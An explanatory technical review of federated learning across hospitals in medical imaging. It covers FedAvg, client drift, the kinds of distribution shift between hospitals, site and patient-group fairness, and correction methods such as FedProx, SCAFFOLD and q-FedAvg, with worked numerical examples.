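# Distribution Shift Across Hospitals in Federated Medical Imaging: Benchmarks, Robustness and Demographic Fairness

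## How hospitals train a shared imaging model, and how their data differ

Federated learning lets several organisations train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with mobile phones in mind. In medical imaging, the organisations are usually hospitals, and the model is a neural network that takes in a scan and returns a diagnosis, the outline of a tumour or a measurement. Training adjusts the network's parameters, often millions of numbers, until its outputs match the answers that come with a set of example images. The hospitals exchange these parameters, but not the images, through a central server.

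Hospitals want partners for training a model because each hospital sees a limited number and range of patients. But partners differ in their scanners, the diseases they see, the people they treat and the years their records cover. These differences make a partner's data useful but also make joint training hard.

### Why the images stay at home

Privacy law is part of the reason hospitals don't pool their patient data. According to *Clinical AI in Radiology*, the American health-privacy act (HIPAA) and the European Union's data protection regulation (GDPR) allow hospitals to collaborate but require safeguards and formal approvals before patient data move. Many institutions cannot or will not go through this process.

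Removing patients' names does not eliminate the privacy risk of sharing scans. In *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature* (2022), Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues trained a network to judge whether two chest X-rays came from the same person, and it was right 95.55% of the time. Someone with a named X-ray could in principle use such a network to look for the same patient in an anonymized collection. Head scans are even harder to anonymize because software can reconstruct a face from them, as Denissen, Laton and colleagues point out in *Real-world federated learning for brain imaging scientists* (2026). They rank trust above the law as a condition for sharing. They also mention a practical obstacle, which is that clinics constantly produce new scans that someone has to keep sending.

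According to *From Donor to Discovery and Diagnosis*, the European Health Data Space will offer another route by letting national bodies issue permits for research on health records inside secure computing environments. The system is due to operate from March 2029.

Federated learning does not fully protect patient privacy, because the shared parameters retain some information about the training images. *Federated learning in cancer imaging* (Shi, Li and Cai, 2026) cites work showing that attackers can infer training data from these parameters. Of the 68 studies it reviews, 36 took no privacy precaution beyond keeping the data on site. Adding random noise to the parameters gives more protection but usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

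### One round of FedAvg

The standard method is federated averaging, or FedAvg, also from McMahan and colleagues. Suppose $K$ hospitals take part, hospital $k$ has $n_k$ images, and all of them together have $n$. Write $w$ for the model's parameters and $F_k(w)$ for the model's average error, or loss, on hospital $k$'s images. FedAvg looks for the $w$ that minimises

$$f(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n} F_k(w).$$

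This is the average loss over all the images, exactly as if they lay in one pile. The aim, then, is the model that pooling would have produced. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The server sends the current parameters $w_t$ to the hospitals.
2. Each hospital works through its own images in small batches. After each batch $b$ it computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and takes a small step the other way: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step.
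3. After an agreed number of passes over its images, each hospital sends its new parameters $w^k_{t+1}$ back.
4. The server averages them, giving each hospital a weight in proportion to its images, and the next round starts from the result:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}.$$

A real network gives a feel for the weights. Denissen and colleagues linked hospitals in Brussels, Greifswald and Prague to predict, from brain MRI, how patients with multiple sclerosis would score on a 90-second test of mental speed. Brussels had 96 images, Greifswald 756 and Prague 2,424, which makes the weights 0.03, 0.23 and 0.74. Now take a single parameter, with invented values. It stands at 0.50 when the round begins, and the hospitals return 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40. The server computes

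$$\frac{96 \times 0.90 + 756 \times 0.60 + 2424 \times 0.40}{3276} \approx 0.46.$$

An unweighted mean would have been 0.63. Brussels asked for by far the largest change and the shared model moved the other way.

In the actual experiment, the server averaged the models from only two of the three hospitals in each round. With the same invented values, a round without Prague would end at 0.63 and a round without Brussels at 0.45, so the result in a federation this small depends considerably on which hospitals take part. Dataset size also affects the local step. If each hospital went through all its images once in batches of ten, Brussels would take about 10 steps per round and Prague about 240.

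Averaging the parameters of two good networks can produce a useless one. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks on separate sets of 600 handwritten digits. The average did badly when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it did better on the full training collection than either network alone. This is why each round begins by sending every hospital the same model. However, both sets of digits were random samples from one collection, and different hospitals' images are not. When the data differ, local training moves each copy of the model towards the optimum for its own hospital, and the average can miss the shared optimum, a problem called client drift.

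### Three hospitals are not a million phones

Much of the theory of federated learning was developed for phones, so some of its assumptions fit hospitals poorly. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes "cross-device" federations, with up to ten billion phones or sensors, from "cross-silo" federations, typically with 2 to 100 organisations. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) similarly puts the number of organisations at usually no more than a hundred.

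In federated training across phones, each phone will probably take part in one round and never return, and 5% or more of the phones in a round are likely to drop out. A hospital is almost always available, can be identified, and can store information between rounds, which allows training methods that would not work with phones. A failure at one participant also matters more among hospitals. One unusual phone among millions has little effect on the average, but one unusual hospital among three may hold most of the data, or may be the small partner that joined because it needed the help.

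### Four ways in which hospitals' data differ

Let $x$ be an image, $y$ the diagnosis and $a$ an attribute of the patient such as age group, sex or skin type. Hospital $k$ at time $t$ draws its cases from a joint distribution, which splits into three parts:

$$P_{k,t}(x, y, a) = P_{k,t}(a)\; P_{k,t}(y \mid a)\; P_{k,t}(x \mid y, a).$$

The joint distribution describes which patients a hospital sees, how common each disease is among them, and what their images look like. A distribution shift is a difference in this distribution between hospitals or between dates. The clinical examples below come from *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) and *FedMedICL* (Alhamoud, Ghunaim and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that combines label, demographic and temporal shift.

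| Shift | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Label | $P_k(y)$, how common each diagnosis is | A skin clinic often sees a condition that is rare in another region |
| Appearance | $P_k(x \mid y, a)$, for technical reasons | One hospital scans prostates at a magnetic field of 3 tesla, another at 1.5 |
| Demographic | $P_k(a)$, the mix of patients | A suburban hospital treats mostly older people |
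| Temporal | $P_{k,t}$ against $P_{k,t'}$, any part of it | COVID-19 arrives in the chest X-rays |

To separate technical differences from differences in the disease itself, Castro and colleagues add a hidden variable $z$, the patient's true anatomy, of which the image is an imperfect measurement. Appearance shift is then a change in $P(x \mid z)$, meaning that the same anatomy produces a different image. If the disease itself takes a different form in the body, $P(z \mid y)$ has changed, and adjusting for the scanner will not help. They also describe a difference outside the four, in which two hospitals would label the same image differently because they follow different grading rules. This can look like label shift, but the remedy is to relabel the images.

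Castro and colleagues use the terms "prevalence", "acquisition" and "population" shift for roughly what the table calls label, appearance and demographic shift. The boundaries between categories also vary in the general machine-learning literature. For example, Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, mention scanner differences under both "covariate shift" and "conditional shift".

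Under temporal shift, a hospital that keeps training a model on recent cases may end up with one that handles new cases but does worse on old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Each training step lowers the error on the current batch but does not protect the parameters that earlier diagnoses depended on. If COVID-19 fills the wards for a year, the model can get better at recognising COVID-19 and worse at recognising the lung diseases it learned before. Researchers can detect this only if they keep the old test images and test the model on them again after each stage of training.

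### Why the shifts arrive together

The table separates what hospitals rarely can. Overall disease rates depend on the mix of patients:

$$P_k(y) = \sum_a P_k(a)\, P_k(y \mid a).$$

Suppose a disease affects 2% of patients under 60 and 12% of older patients at every hospital. At a hospital where 80% of patients are under 60, 4% of all patients will have the disease. At one where only 20% are under 60, 10% will have it. This 2.5-fold difference in prevalence is label shift caused entirely by age.

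The images change along with the rates. Brains shrink both with age and in Alzheimer's disease, so a classifier that relies on shrinkage alone may do worse on younger patients who have the disease and on older people who don't, according to *Causal machine learning for healthcare and precision medicine*. Scanners can differ along with patients' ages, too. In a hypothetical case from Castro and colleagues, a team trains a prostate-cancer model on research scans of mostly younger men, taken on a 3-tesla machine, then uses it in ordinary clinics with older men and 1.5-tesla machines. The model may learn to treat image quality as a sign of cancer risk. Images can also change over time, since mammography software affects how they look and is routinely updated, as *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* notes.

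The hospitals in the Brussels–Greifswald–Prague network also differ in several ways at once. Brussels has the oldest patients on average (47.9 years, against 43.5 and 42.2), the lowest scores on the mental-speed test, the fewest images and the only Philips scanners among the three. If the shared model does badly in Brussels, there are at least four possible causes.

Something similar happened with breast-cancer models trained without federation. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (Moffett, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained at Duke University on mammograms from Emory University and from the company iCAD. Their AUC for telling malignant masses from benign ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, fell by 0.12 on average. About four in five of the Duke test images came from GE machines, while all the Emory images came from Hologic machines.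 Patients aged 50 or under supplied 17% of the images at Duke and 30% at Emory. The authors attribute the loss to shifts in the data together with small datasets, which seems right, but this kind of comparison cannot show how much of the loss was due to machines, ages or chance. Emory contributed only 58 patients, and the uncertainty ranges for malignancy overlapped at all three sites.

### What patient mix does to an overall score

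A difference in patient mix can move a hospital's score even when the model treats every kind of patient just as it did before. Suppose a model is 90% accurate in group A and 70% accurate in group B. At a hospital where 80% of patients belong to group A, overall accuracy is

$$0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 70\% = 86\%.$$

At a hospital with 20% in group A it is

$$0.2 \times 90\% + 0.8 \times 70\% = 74\%.$$

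Overall accuracy is 12 points lower at the second hospital, even though the model's accuracy for each patient group is the same at both hospitals. Someone who saw only the two totals might suspect a fault in the second hospital's scanner. Recalculating accuracy with the same patient mix at both hospitals, such as half from each group, gives 80% for each and removes the gap. Real gaps will seldom disappear completely, because accuracy within a group can also differ between hospitals. To check for such differences, researchers need the accuracy for each group at each hospital, but many datasets record too little about patients to calculate it.

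### Scores

Accuracy is misleading when a disease is rare. If 50 of 1,000 patients are ill, a model that classifies everyone as healthy is 95% accurate but misses all 50. Two error rates make this failure visible. The false negative rate is the share of ill patients the model classifies as healthy, here 100%. The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients it classifies as ill, here 0%.

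Both rates depend on a threshold, since most models produce a score and someone has to decide how high it must be to raise an alarm. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a random ill patient a higher score than a random healthy one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold, but clinics still have to choose one. If a new scanner raised every patient's score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUC would not change, but the old threshold would flag many more healthy people. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when British screening services tried Google's mammography system, the live cases differed enough from the earlier ones that the threshold needed recalibration.

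The usual measure for outlines is the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the model's outline and the radiologist's, divided by the sum of their areas. If each marks 100 pixels and they agree on 80, the Dice score is 160/200, or 0.80.

Whether federated learning appears worse than training on pooled data can depend on the metric. *Comparing decentralized machine learning and AI clinical models* (Diniz, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) gathered 160 articles that compared federated and similar methods with pooled training. Pooled training scored higher in 78% of comparisons on accuracy and Dice, but in only 51% on AUC. Models trained across sites may rank patients about as well as pooled models but do worse when those rankings are turned into decisions. Or the studies that report AUC may differ in other ways from those that report accuracy.

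An average over hospitals can hide poor performance at one of them, so some researchers report worst-client performance, the model's score at the hospital where it does worst. In the multiple sclerosis network, the average error was 9.19 points on the mental-speed test. The error was 8.98 in Prague, 9.67 in Greifswald and 10.71 in Brussels, which is the worst-client figure. The average is close to Prague's because Prague holds three quarters of the images. Brussels had about 19 test images, so some of the gap between it and the other hospitals may be due to chance.

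### Fair to hospitals, fair to patients

Worst-client performance is about site fairness: does the model work about equally well at every participating hospital? Group fairness asks the same about patients of different ages, sexes, races or skin types. A model can have either without the other. Take two hospitals of equal size, each with half its patients in group A and half in group B, and two invented models:

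| Accuracy | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1, group A | 90% | 90% |
| Hospital 1, group B | 70% | 90% |
| Hospital 2, group A | 90% | 70% |
| Hospital 2, group B | 70% | 70% |
| Hospital 1 / hospital 2 overall | 80% / 80% | 90% / 70% |
| Group A / group B overall | 90% / 70% | 80% / 80% |

Model 1 performs equally well overall at both hospitals, but it performs poorly for group B at each one. Model 2 performs poorly for all patients at hospital 2, although its overall performance is equal across groups.

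Methods that improve one kind of fairness may therefore do nothing for the other. Shi and colleagues describe a kidney-cancer experiment in which a different averaging rule raised accuracy at the smallest institution from 75.3% to 83.5%. This improved site fairness, but accuracy could still differ by any amount between old and young patients.

Equal accuracy isn't enough for group fairness either. Suppose each group has 100 patients, 20 of them ill. In group A, the model misses 10 ill patients and raises no false alarms. In group B, it finds all 20 and raises 10 false alarms. Accuracy is 90% in both groups, but half the ill patients in group A go undiagnosed.

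### What each kind of study can show

Researchers can prove mathematically how FedAvg behaves for a given amount of difference between hospitals, but the proof doesn't establish how much real hospitals differ. In controlled simulations, they split one dataset into simulated hospitals, or alter the images to mimic another scanner, and change one factor at a time. They can then identify what caused a drop in performance, but the size of the drop depends on the shift they simulated. Benchmarks test many methods under the same conditions, sometimes with several shifts at once. This ranks the methods fairly under those conditions but makes it harder to tell why one performed best.

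Data from separate hospitals contain the differences that matter in practice, all mixed together. Researchers often hold all these data on one computer and simulate the federation, which leaves out the slow connections, incompatible software and absent partners found in working federations. For a hospital considering a model it did not help to train, the relevant evidence is an external test, on data from a hospital outside the federation. Such tests are scarce, and Shi and colleagues found them in only 12 of the 68 cancer-imaging studies they reviewed. Of the 68 studies, 34 used artificial divisions of a dataset, 32 simulated a federation with data that kept their real site boundaries, and six trained across a real network, with some studies in more than one category.

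With records spanning several years, researchers can train a model on earlier years and test it on later ones. This can show that the model's performance has declined, but machines, patients and treatments tend to change over the same period, so the cause is hard to identify. Fairness audits break down the scores by patient group and can reveal gaps that averages hide. They require hospitals to have recorded the attribute that defines the groups, and the smallest group must have enough patients to distinguish a gap from noise.

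## Why averaging fails when hospitals differ: the mathematical account

When the hospitals' data differ, FedAvg usually converges to a different model from the one pooled training would produce, even if every hospital joins every round and uses all its images at each step, and however long training runs. *FedSplit* (Pathak and Wainwright, 2020) proved this for a broad class of simple models. An example with two hospitals and a single parameter shows why it happens.

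### Client drift with two hospitals

Let hospital $k$'s loss be

$$F_k(w) = \frac{a_k}{2}(w - c_k)^2.$$

Here $c_k$ is the parameter value that suits the hospital's own patients best, and the curvature $a_k$ sets how fast the loss grows away from it. Hospital A has $a=1$ and $c=0$, hospital B has $a=9$ and $c=10$, and the two have equal weights. The average loss is lowest where the two slopes cancel:

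$$1\cdot w + 9\,(w-10) = 0, \qquad w = 9.$$

The shared optimum lies close to B's own because an error of a given size costs B nine times as much.

Now run FedAvg with a step size of $\eta = 0.1$. The gradient at hospital $k$ is $a_k(w-c_k)$, so each local step multiplies the distance to $c_k$ by $1-\eta a_k$. Hospital A keeps 90% of its distance at each step and B keeps 10%. After $H$ steps from the shared value $w$, hospital $k$ sends back $c_k + (1-\eta a_k)^H (w-c_k)$. Training comes to rest when the average of the returned values equals the value the server sent out, which gives

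$$w_\infty = \frac{\sum_k C_k\, c_k}{\sum_k C_k}, \qquad C_k = 1-(1-\eta a_k)^H.$$

In one round, local training at hospital $k$ moves the model a fraction $C_k$ of the way to that hospital's optimum. *What Makes Local Updates Effective* (Patel, 2025) derives the same formula for models with many parameters, with matrices in place of $a_k$.

| Local steps per round | FedAvg settles at | Average loss | Loss at A | Loss at B |
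|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | 22.5 | 40.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 8.39 | 23.4 | 35.2 | 11.7 |
| 10 | 6.06 | 44.2 | 18.3 | 70.0 |
| Until local training finishes | 5.00 | 62.5 | 12.5 | 112.5 |

With one local step, each hospital moves in proportion to the slope of its loss, so the average of the moves is an ordinary gradient step on the average loss. With many steps, each hospital reaches its own optimum and stops. The server then averages 0 and 10, which ignores the fact that errors raise the loss much more at B. *SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2019) describes this as client drift. Drift raises the average loss but not necessarily the loss at every hospital. Here, A's loss falls by more than two thirds as the model moves away from the shared optimum.

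With more local steps, the model converges in fewer rounds. With ten steps per round, the toy model covers 83% of the remaining distance to the point where it settles in each round, against 50% with one step. *Convergence and Accuracy Trade-Offs in Federated Learning and Meta-Learning* (Charles, 2021) showed that this trade-off between speed and accuracy is general for quadratic losses, because local training minimises a substitute loss, which can be easier to minimise but has its minimum in a different place. A smaller step size brings the two minima closer together. With ten steps of 0.01 instead of 0.1, FedAvg settles at 8.65 but covers only 35% of the distance per round. *Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging's Bias and Federated Richardson-Romberg Extrapolation* (Mangold, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) found that the error grows roughly in proportion to $\eta(H-1)$ while $\eta H$ is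 small, and that this also holds for smooth bowl-shaped losses that are not quadratic.

Drift occurs only when hospitals differ in both their local optima and their curvatures. Patel's bound on the gap contains the spread of the optima multiplied by the spread of the curvatures, so the gap vanishes if either is zero. If both hospitals had $a=9$, FedAvg would settle at 5, the right answer, for any number of local steps. But a single scanner difference can produce both spreads. In a model that multiplies one image feature by $w$ to predict an outcome, with squared error as the loss, the curvature is the average squared value of the feature. A scanner that tripled every reading would multiply the curvature by nine and divide the best $w$ by three.

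### What the toy case leaves out

In the toy model, both hospitals take the same number of steps per round, but real hospitals with more images usually take more. The model would settle at 9.09 if A took one step per round and B took ten, and at 5.80 if A took ten and B took one. A hospital that takes more steps therefore pulls the shared model towards its own optimum, in addition to the effect of any extra weight it has in the average.

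In practice, hospitals also train on small random batches. Mangold and colleagues show that the resulting noise adds a separate error when the loss is not quadratic, even when the hospitals have identical data. This error shrinks as more hospitals join.

The biggest omission is the shape of the loss. A neural network's loss has many low points and curves downwards in places, where the formula above no longer applies. *FedPD* (2020) gives an extreme example in which two clients have the losses $\tfrac12 w^2$ and $-\tfrac12 w^2$. The average loss is zero everywhere, so every value of $w$ is equally good, yet FedAvg diverges whenever the clients take more than one local step. With ten local steps at a learning rate of 0.1, it multiplies $w$ by 1.47 in every round.

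The toy case may also overstate the harm, because it measures distance from the best training loss rather than the quality of predictions for patients. *A Non-parametric View of FedAvg and FedProx* (2021) reports simulations with known true parameters in which FedAvg with five or ten local steps missed the minimum of the training loss but came almost as close to the true parameters as ordinary centralised training. Drift is therefore a reason to expect trouble when hospitals differ, but experiments are needed to measure how much it reduces accuracy.

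### One image, two correct answers

Label shift causes a problem that would remain even if drift disappeared. Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients at hospital A and 50% at hospital B, and that a calibrated model trained at A gives an image a score of 0.5. Calibrated means that among patients who receive this score, half are ill. Bayes' rule splits the odds of illness into what the image shows and how common the disease is:

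$$\frac{P(\text{ill}\mid x)}{P(\text{healthy}\mid x)} = \frac{P(x\mid \text{ill})}{P(x\mid \text{healthy})} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi},$$

where $\pi$ is the prevalence. At A, the odds before seeing the image are 1 to 9, and the score of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1 afterwards. The image must therefore be nine times as likely to come from an ill patient as from a healthy one. At B the odds start at 1 to 1, so the same image brings them to 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9. In general, a score $p$ from a site with prevalence $\pi$ becomes

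$$p' = \frac{p\,\pi'/\pi}{p\,\pi'/\pi + (1-p)(1-\pi')/(1-\pi)}$$

at a site with prevalence $\pi'$.

A shared model can't output both scores without information about which hospital an image comes from. If the hospitals contribute equally many images, the pooled prevalence is 30% and the best single score is 0.79, which is too high for A and too low for B. Correcting the scores for each hospital's prevalence leaves the AUC within a hospital unchanged but moves some patients' scores across a fixed threshold.

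The same formula applies to class balancing, in which a hospital draws its training batches so that each diagnosis appears equally often. With two diagnoses, the model learns as if the prevalence were 50% at every hospital. This removes one source of disagreement between them, but the scores then need converting back to each hospital's real prevalence before anyone reads them as probabilities.

All of this assumes that $P(x\mid y)$ is the same at both sites, meaning that ill patients at A and B produce the same range of images, and so do healthy patients. *Shift Happens* (Bhope, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2025) includes this assumption in its definition of label shift and gives regional and seasonal changes in disease rates as a healthcare example. The assumption fails if the scanners differ, if one hospital receives more advanced cases, or if the patients differ in a way that affects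 the images. Suppose a certain shadow appears in 45% of ill patients at both hospitals, in 5% of healthy patients at A and in 15% of the older healthy patients at B. The shadow multiplies the odds of illness by nine at A but by only three at B. For a patient at B with the shadow, the correct probability of illness is 0.75, but the correction would still give 0.9. Correcting within age groups would help if age explained the difference and the hospitals recorded patients' ages.

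A hospital also needs to know its current prevalence, which is difficult when new images have no diagnoses yet. Park, Joe and colleagues (2026), in *Fed-ADE*, use an established method that works backwards from the model's known error rates. Suppose the model flags 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, and at a new hospital it flags 45% of everyone. Then

$$0.8\,\pi' + 0.1\,(1-\pi') = 0.45, \qquad \pi' = 0.5.$$

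This way of estimating prevalence fails under the same conditions as the correction. If the prevalence stayed at 10% but a new scanner doubled the false positive rate to 20%, the model would flag 26% of patients, and the method would give an estimate of 23%.

### Restraining or correcting local training

FedProx, which Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, adds a penalty for moving away from the shared model. In round $t$, hospital $k$ minimises

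$$F_k(w) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\lVert w - w_t\rVert^2$$

instead of $F_k(w)$ alone. In the toy case with complete local training, the resting point moves from 5 to 6.43 with $\mu=1$, to 8.33 with $\mu=9$ and to 8.93 with $\mu=100$. It never reaches 9, and Pathak and Wainwright prove that FedProx generally misses the shared optimum. A strong penalty is also slow: at $\mu=100$ the model covers less than 5% of the remaining distance per round.

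In tests on highly varied, non-medical data, FedProx was on average 22 percentage points more accurate than FedAvg. The penalty isn't the only reason for this gain, because FedProx also uses unfinished work from slow participants, which FedAvg discarded in these simulations.

SCAFFOLD changes the direction of the local steps. Each hospital stores an estimate $g_k$ of its own gradient, the server stores their average $g$, and the local step becomes

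$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\big(\nabla F_k(w) - g_k + g\big).$$

At the toy optimum of 9, the gradients are $+9$ at A and $-9$ at B. Once the hospitals have learned these values, subtracting them makes the corrected gradient zero at both, so the model stays at 9. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) likewise describes the ideal correction as minus the local gradient at the shared optimum.

SCAFFOLD's corrections come from the previous round, though, so the local steps must be small. If each hospital measures $g_k$ at the model it received a round earlier, ten local steps with a step size of 0.1 make the toy model swing further and further from 9, while ten with a step size of 0.05 make it converge to 9. SCAFFOLD also requires each participant to store $g_k$ between rounds, which hospitals can do.

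Both methods address drift, whichever shift caused it, but neither changes the target, which may suit some hospitals poorly. In the toy case, A's loss at the shared optimum is nine times B's.

### Giving more weight to hospitals with high losses

q-FedAvg does change the target. Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, replace the average loss with

$$f_q(w) = \sum_k \frac{p_k}{q+1}\,F_k(w)^{q+1},$$

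where $p_k$ is hospital $k$'s usual weight. The gradient of each term is $p_k F_k(w)^q\,\nabla F_k(w)$, so a hospital's influence grows with its current loss. With $q=0$ this is the FedAvg objective. With $q=1$, the optimum of the toy case moves from 9 to 8.12, A's loss falls from 40.5 to 33.0 and B's rises from 4.5 to 15.9. As $q$ grows, the optimum approaches 7.5, where both losses are 28.1 and the worst-off hospital is as well off as one shared model can make it.

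In the paper that introduced it, q-FedAvg reduced the variance of accuracy across clients by 45% on average and kept the average accuracy about the same. It responds to any shift that leaves one hospital with a high loss, whatever the cause. A hospital with blurred images or unreliable diagnoses would therefore also gain influence, and the shared model might get worse for the other hospitals without improving much for that one.

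### Training more than one model

If no single model suits every hospital, each hospital can train a partly different one. Personalised federated learning often splits the network into shared layers, which the server averages, and personal layers, which stay at the hospital. In Fed-ADE, hospitals train all their layers, the server averages the shared ones, and each hospital then adjusts its personal layers with the shared ones fixed. In FedBN, a method aimed at scanner differences, each hospital keeps its own version of the layers that standardise the network's internal signals. Personal layers can adjust for differences in appearance or prevalence, but they learn from only one hospital's images, which is a serious limit for the small hospitals that most need partners. There is also no obvious choice of personal layers for a hospital that took no part in training.

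Clustered federated learning averages models only among similar hospitals. Within a group $S$, the model is the mean of its members' parameters, $w_S = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k\in S} w_k$. The difficulty is choosing the groups. In *Distributionally Robust Clustered Federated Learning*, Konti, Riess and colleagues (2024) consider the worst loss a candidate model could have at each hospital if the hospital's patients differed somewhat from its records. They then choose the groups that make the sum of these worst-case losses as small as they can. Each hospital decides how large a difference to guard against. They develop the method for linear and logistic regression, where the worst case can be computed, but not for the deep networks that read scans.

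Fixed groups go out of date when a hospital's data change. In *Federated Learning with Profile Mapping under Distribution Shifts and Drifts* by Li, Fenoglio and colleagues (2026), every client therefore sends a short statistical profile of its data in each round, with noise added for privacy. The server compares it with the profiles from the round before and gives the model of earlier client $j$ the weight

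$$\frac{e^{-D_{j}}}{\sum_{i} e^{-D_{i}}},$$

where $D_j$ is the distance between the two profiles. Three earlier models at distances 0, 1 and 3 would get weights of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, and a cut-off of 0.1 would remove the last. A hospital whose patients change can thus pick up a model that another hospital trained on similar patients. Accuracy rose by up to 12 percentage points on average over the best of ten competing methods across six benchmarks. Bhope and colleagues keep a library of expert models instead, and start a new one when a group of clients produces images unlike anything the existing experts have seen.

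None of this prevents a model from forgetting. *C2FL* (Domini, Aguzzi and colleagues, 2026) combines clustering with replay, in which a client mixes stored old examples into its current training data. The method is for mobile devices and assumes that clients' data are similar within a region and clearly less similar across regions. Hospitals may not fall into such neat groups, because one hospital can use the same type of scanner as a second and have patients of similar ages to a third.

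| Method | What it changes | Shift it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| FedProx, SCAFFOLD | Local training steps | Drift from any shift between hospitals |
| q-FedAvg | Weight of each hospital's loss | Any shift that leaves a whole hospital with a high loss |
| Prevalence correction | Scores after training | Label shift, between hospitals or over time |
| Personal layers | Which parameters hospitals share | Mainly appearance and label shift between hospitals |
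| Clustered models | Which hospitals share | Any shift that separates hospitals into groups; temporal shift if the groups can change |
| Replay | Which images a hospital trains on | Forgetting under temporal shift |

### What the theorems assume and guarantee

The toy result seems to conflict with proofs that FedAvg reaches the shared optimum. The difference is the step size. Li, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data*, let it shrink as training goes on, and proved that the gap to the lowest average loss then falls in proportion to $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of local steps. They also constructed a case where a fixed step size leaves a permanent gap. Their guarantee requires losses shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, gradients of limited size and limited noise. The bound grows with the square of the number of extra local steps per round,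 and with

$$\Gamma = F^* - \sum_k p_k F_k^*,$$

the lowest average loss one model can reach minus the average of the lowest losses the hospitals could reach separately. In the toy case $\Gamma$ is 22.5. It measures how much the hospitals give up by sharing a model, and no optimiser can win it back without training more than one.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the slowdown is not just a weakness of earlier proofs. For any amount of difference between the clients' gradients, there are loss functions on which FedAvg with at least two local steps has an error of order $1/R^2$ after $R$ rounds, even with exact gradients and every client participating. SCAFFOLD's guarantee holds without a limit on how much the gradients differ.

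The guarantees are weaker for neural networks. The FedProx theorem covers losses with many low points, but it guarantees only that training reaches a model around which the average loss is nearly flat, and such a model may still be poor. The proof also assumes that the server picks $m$ clients at random in each round, and it requires the clients' dissimilarity, a ratio that equals 1 when their gradients agree, to stay below $\sqrt{m}$. This limit leaves plenty of room with thousands of phones, but with three hospitals it is only 1.73, and in the toy case the ratio is already about 19 at $w=8.9$. FedProx may well work there anyway, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Li, Sahu and colleagues point out that their theory doesn't show FedProx to be better than averaging gradients after every step.

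Patel's thesis explains that local steps beat averaging after every step only if the hospitals' loss functions have similar curvature. If the analysis limits only how far apart the gradients are, no method of this kind can improve on averaging after every step in the worst case. Federated learning adopted local steps to spare phones from constant communication, but a few well-connected hospitals could average more often.

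Theory for data that change over time is newer. Patel proves that if the data may change arbitrarily from round to round, and every client can compute its full gradient, collaboration doesn't improve the worst-case result at all. Real change is rarely that arbitrary. For example, an epidemic that reaches one hospital first could give the others useful warning. Park and colleagues let each client learn faster when its average predictions and internal image features change. They prove that the change in predictions tracks the true change in disease rates, up to an error that adds up over time. But the proof assumes that the predictions stay close to the true diagnoses, which may not hold after a large shift.

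Convergence theorems concern the training images, while generalisation theorems bound how much worse a model can do on new patients from a specified population. Hoeffding's inequality puts a model's true accuracy within 31 percentage points of its measured accuracy, with 95% confidence, when a hospital has 19 test patients, and within about 6 points when it has 485. It assumes that future patients come from the same population and are imaged on the same scanner. Li, Sanjabi and colleagues extend earlier bounds to q-FedAvg, and these hold for the worst-case mixture of the participating clients. A hospital outside the federation, with a scanner that no participant uses, is not such a mixture, so these bounds do not cover it. The worst-case losses of Konti and colleagues cover patients who differ from the recorded data by up to a distance each hospital chose, but nobody can know in advance how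 far next year's patients will be from that data.

### What a low average promises a small hospital or a minority

Suppose training succeeds completely and finds the lowest possible average loss. Since losses are never negative, all this implies for hospital $k$ is

$$F_k(w) \le \frac{f(w)}{p_k}.$$

Brussels has a weight of 0.03 in the multiple sclerosis network, so an average loss of 0.1 would be compatible with a loss of 3.4 there, 34 times the average. A change that raises the loss in Brussels by 1 lowers the average as long as the loss at each of the other two hospitals falls by a little over 0.03. Equal weights or q-FedAvg would protect Brussels more, because the server receives its loss as a separate number.

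A minority spread over all the hospitals has no such number. Say that 5% of patients at every hospital belong to group B, and compare two invented models:

| | Loss, group A | Loss, group B | Loss at every hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.145 |
| Model 2 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.153 |

FedAvg selects model 1, which is five times as bad for group B. So does q-FedAvg for every value of $q$, because all the hospitals have the same loss, so none gets extra weight. SCAFFOLD and FedProx aim to minimize the same average loss as FedAvg, and clustering finds no difference between the hospitals. Li, Sanjabi and colleagues acknowledge that their notion of fairness concerns clients and extends to patient groups only where clients are divided by group. To choose model 2, training has to measure group B's loss separately, as group-fairness methods do.

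## Controlled experiments on scanner and image differences

In theory, differences between scanners can worsen a shared model's performance, but the theory doesn't predict by how much at a particular hospital. Researchers measure this effect in simulations, where they take one collection of scans and change the images' appearance in a different way for each simulated hospital.

### How a scanner changes an image

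An MRI scanner sends radio pulses into the body and builds an image from the signal that returns. A stronger magnet gives more signal relative to noise. The protocol sets the resolution, the slice thickness and the timing of the pulses, which determines which tissues look bright. The vendor's software then combines the signals, filters them and rescales the brightness.

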